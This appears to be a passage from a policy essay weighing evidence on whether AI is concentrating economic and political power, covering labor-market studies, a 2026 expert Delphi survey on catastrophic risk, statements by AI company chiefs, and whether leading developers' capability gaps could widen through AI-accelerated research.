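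Free models may help people less if they have no money to invest. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) note that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. To profit from it, a business also needs something scarce, such as a patent, a secret, or the capital to build a product. For example, a free model might help a thousand small firms design promising drugs, but only firms that could pay for clinical trials could sell them.

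Vincent and colleagues expect AI to concentrate income further by making it easier to profit from published work without paying its authors. They want journalists, researchers and artists to bargain collectively with AI companies. That could give them a share of the income, but it could also raise costs for small developers, who are less able to pay than large ones. The paper gives good reasons why income might become concentrated, but doesn't measure whether it has.

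The evidence on wages and jobs is disputed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 11 occupations in Denmark and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of them.

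Both findings could be right, since an employer can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's pay, and the Danish data came from an earlier period. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after a hiring boom, which would have hurt many of the same young people. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues allowed for shocks to particular firms in the first version of their study and still found a gap. It is reasonable to think AI explains part of the gap, but harm to one age group in some occupations is much narrower than the general loss of economic value that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

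### What 272 experts expected

Most of these figures describe the present or recent past. A Delphi study that Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026 covers the next few years. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and may then revise their answers. This helps remove disagreements that come only from misreading a question.

The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over five years. Putting 18 points on "catastrophic" meant giving it an 18% chance.

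On a scale from 1 to 5, the average expected severity was 3.49 for competitive dynamics and 3.47 for power centralisation. The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 16.6% for competitive dynamics (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) and 18.0% for power centralisation (12.1% to 24.8%). The severity scores are nearly equal and the intervals largely overlap, so the study gives no good reason to rank one risk above the other.

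In a separate question, all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list. Power centralisation came second, with 23.5% choosing it, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. One expert thought power centralisation would be especially persistent because the organisations developing AI are often best placed to profit from it, and so can build on their advantage.

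These ratings are evidence of what people who study AI risk believe, and they should carry some weight because many of those people know the field well. But they don't measure whether power is in fact concentrating. The definition of power centralisation that the experts received also includes unfair distribution of benefits, so someone worried about a dictatorship and someone worried about low wages could give the same rating.

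There are also reasons to think the probabilities are too high. Experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than those who don't, and only about a fifth of the people invited through two of the four recruitment channels completed this one. Forecasters with a good record tend to give extreme outcomes lower probabilities than specialists do. In forecasting tournaments, estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, though the tournaments defined catastrophe much more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths. The experts in the survey also saw one another's answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had answered independently.

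### Two chief executives on concentration

Some people who hold this power say they are uneasy about it. In February 2026, while in India for the AI Impact Summit, Amodei told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that there was "a certain randomness" in who ended up leading the fastest-growing AI companies. Gupta reports that Amodei was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with power concentrating "almost overnight, almost by accident".

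Amodei is well placed to know how quickly it happened, but he also has a stake in the matter. His admission would be more convincing if it had gone against his interests. He wasn't offering to give up any of Anthropic's power, and public concern about AI companies helps the case for regulation that he was already making. "By accident" is also only partly right. Luck may have helped decide which people ended up with the most power, but their companies raised enormous sums in order to lead. Each company could have aimed for the lead without wanting power to be concentrated, which is how the argument about competition would explain the result.

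In August, Altman expressed a similar worry that a handful of companies or people might control AI, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands*. Altman also thought that people frightened of losing control of AI might help bring about that concentration by trading away too much liberty for safety. Wheatley took the remark as aimed at Amodei. By the end of November, OpenAI was itself proposing shared limits on how capable AI may become.

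The two rivals agree that concentration is a danger, and their agreement is slightly stronger evidence than either man's word alone. Neither has proposed publishing his company's best model, which is the remedy that would hurt his company most. OpenAI had released two much weaker open-weight models by August, and Anthropic had released none.

### What each view can claim

AI power is spreading by some measures and concentrating by others. The top developers have only short leads over their rivals, open-weight models are a few months behind the best models, and hundreds of millions of people use AI. These facts are evidence for people who think wide access protects everyone. But a few companies own much of the computing power, and developers keep some abilities for themselves or for chosen partners, which is why other people fear a seizure of power.

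The short leads also support the argument about competition. If the typical leading model stays in front for seven weeks, a six-week delay like the one Anthropic announced in November uses up nearly all of that time. Close competition keeps any one company from dominating, but it also means that each can fall behind by being cautious. Close rivals reliably protect bystanders only if defence takes few resources and customers can switch, and the index measures neither condition.

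The income figures are the most relevant to gradual disempowerment, and so far they support that view only weakly. They are also little evidence against it, because its supporters predict a slow change and would expect roughly this result at this stage.

### Whether a small gap will stay small

Cotra's point that a difference in ability can grow even when the lag in months stays steady applies to these figures too. At 14 index points a year, four months of progress adds about 4.7 points. If progress were nine times as fast, as in an estimate that Davidson and colleagues cite, four months would add 42 points, more than the index rose from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the leading models of June 2026.

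Judging by OpenAI's figures, research had not sped up that much by October 2026, though AI was doing more of the work. The company estimated that agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

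The work that people still do limits how much agents can speed up research. If agents do a share *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. The pace doubles if agents do half the work, but they would have to do about 89% of it to reach nine times the old pace. OpenAI's success rates don't measure what share of all its research agents can do, and some experiments take just as long however quickly somebody writes the code. Both points suggest that a ninefold speed-up was still some way off, but the success rate on the longer tasks had more than doubled in seven months.

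The gap could also shrink. Followers can use the same agents to speed up their own research, and open-weight models give them some of that help for free. Much depends on whether the leader's unreleased models are far better than the ones its rivals can get. Outsiders would learn little about that difference from a public index.
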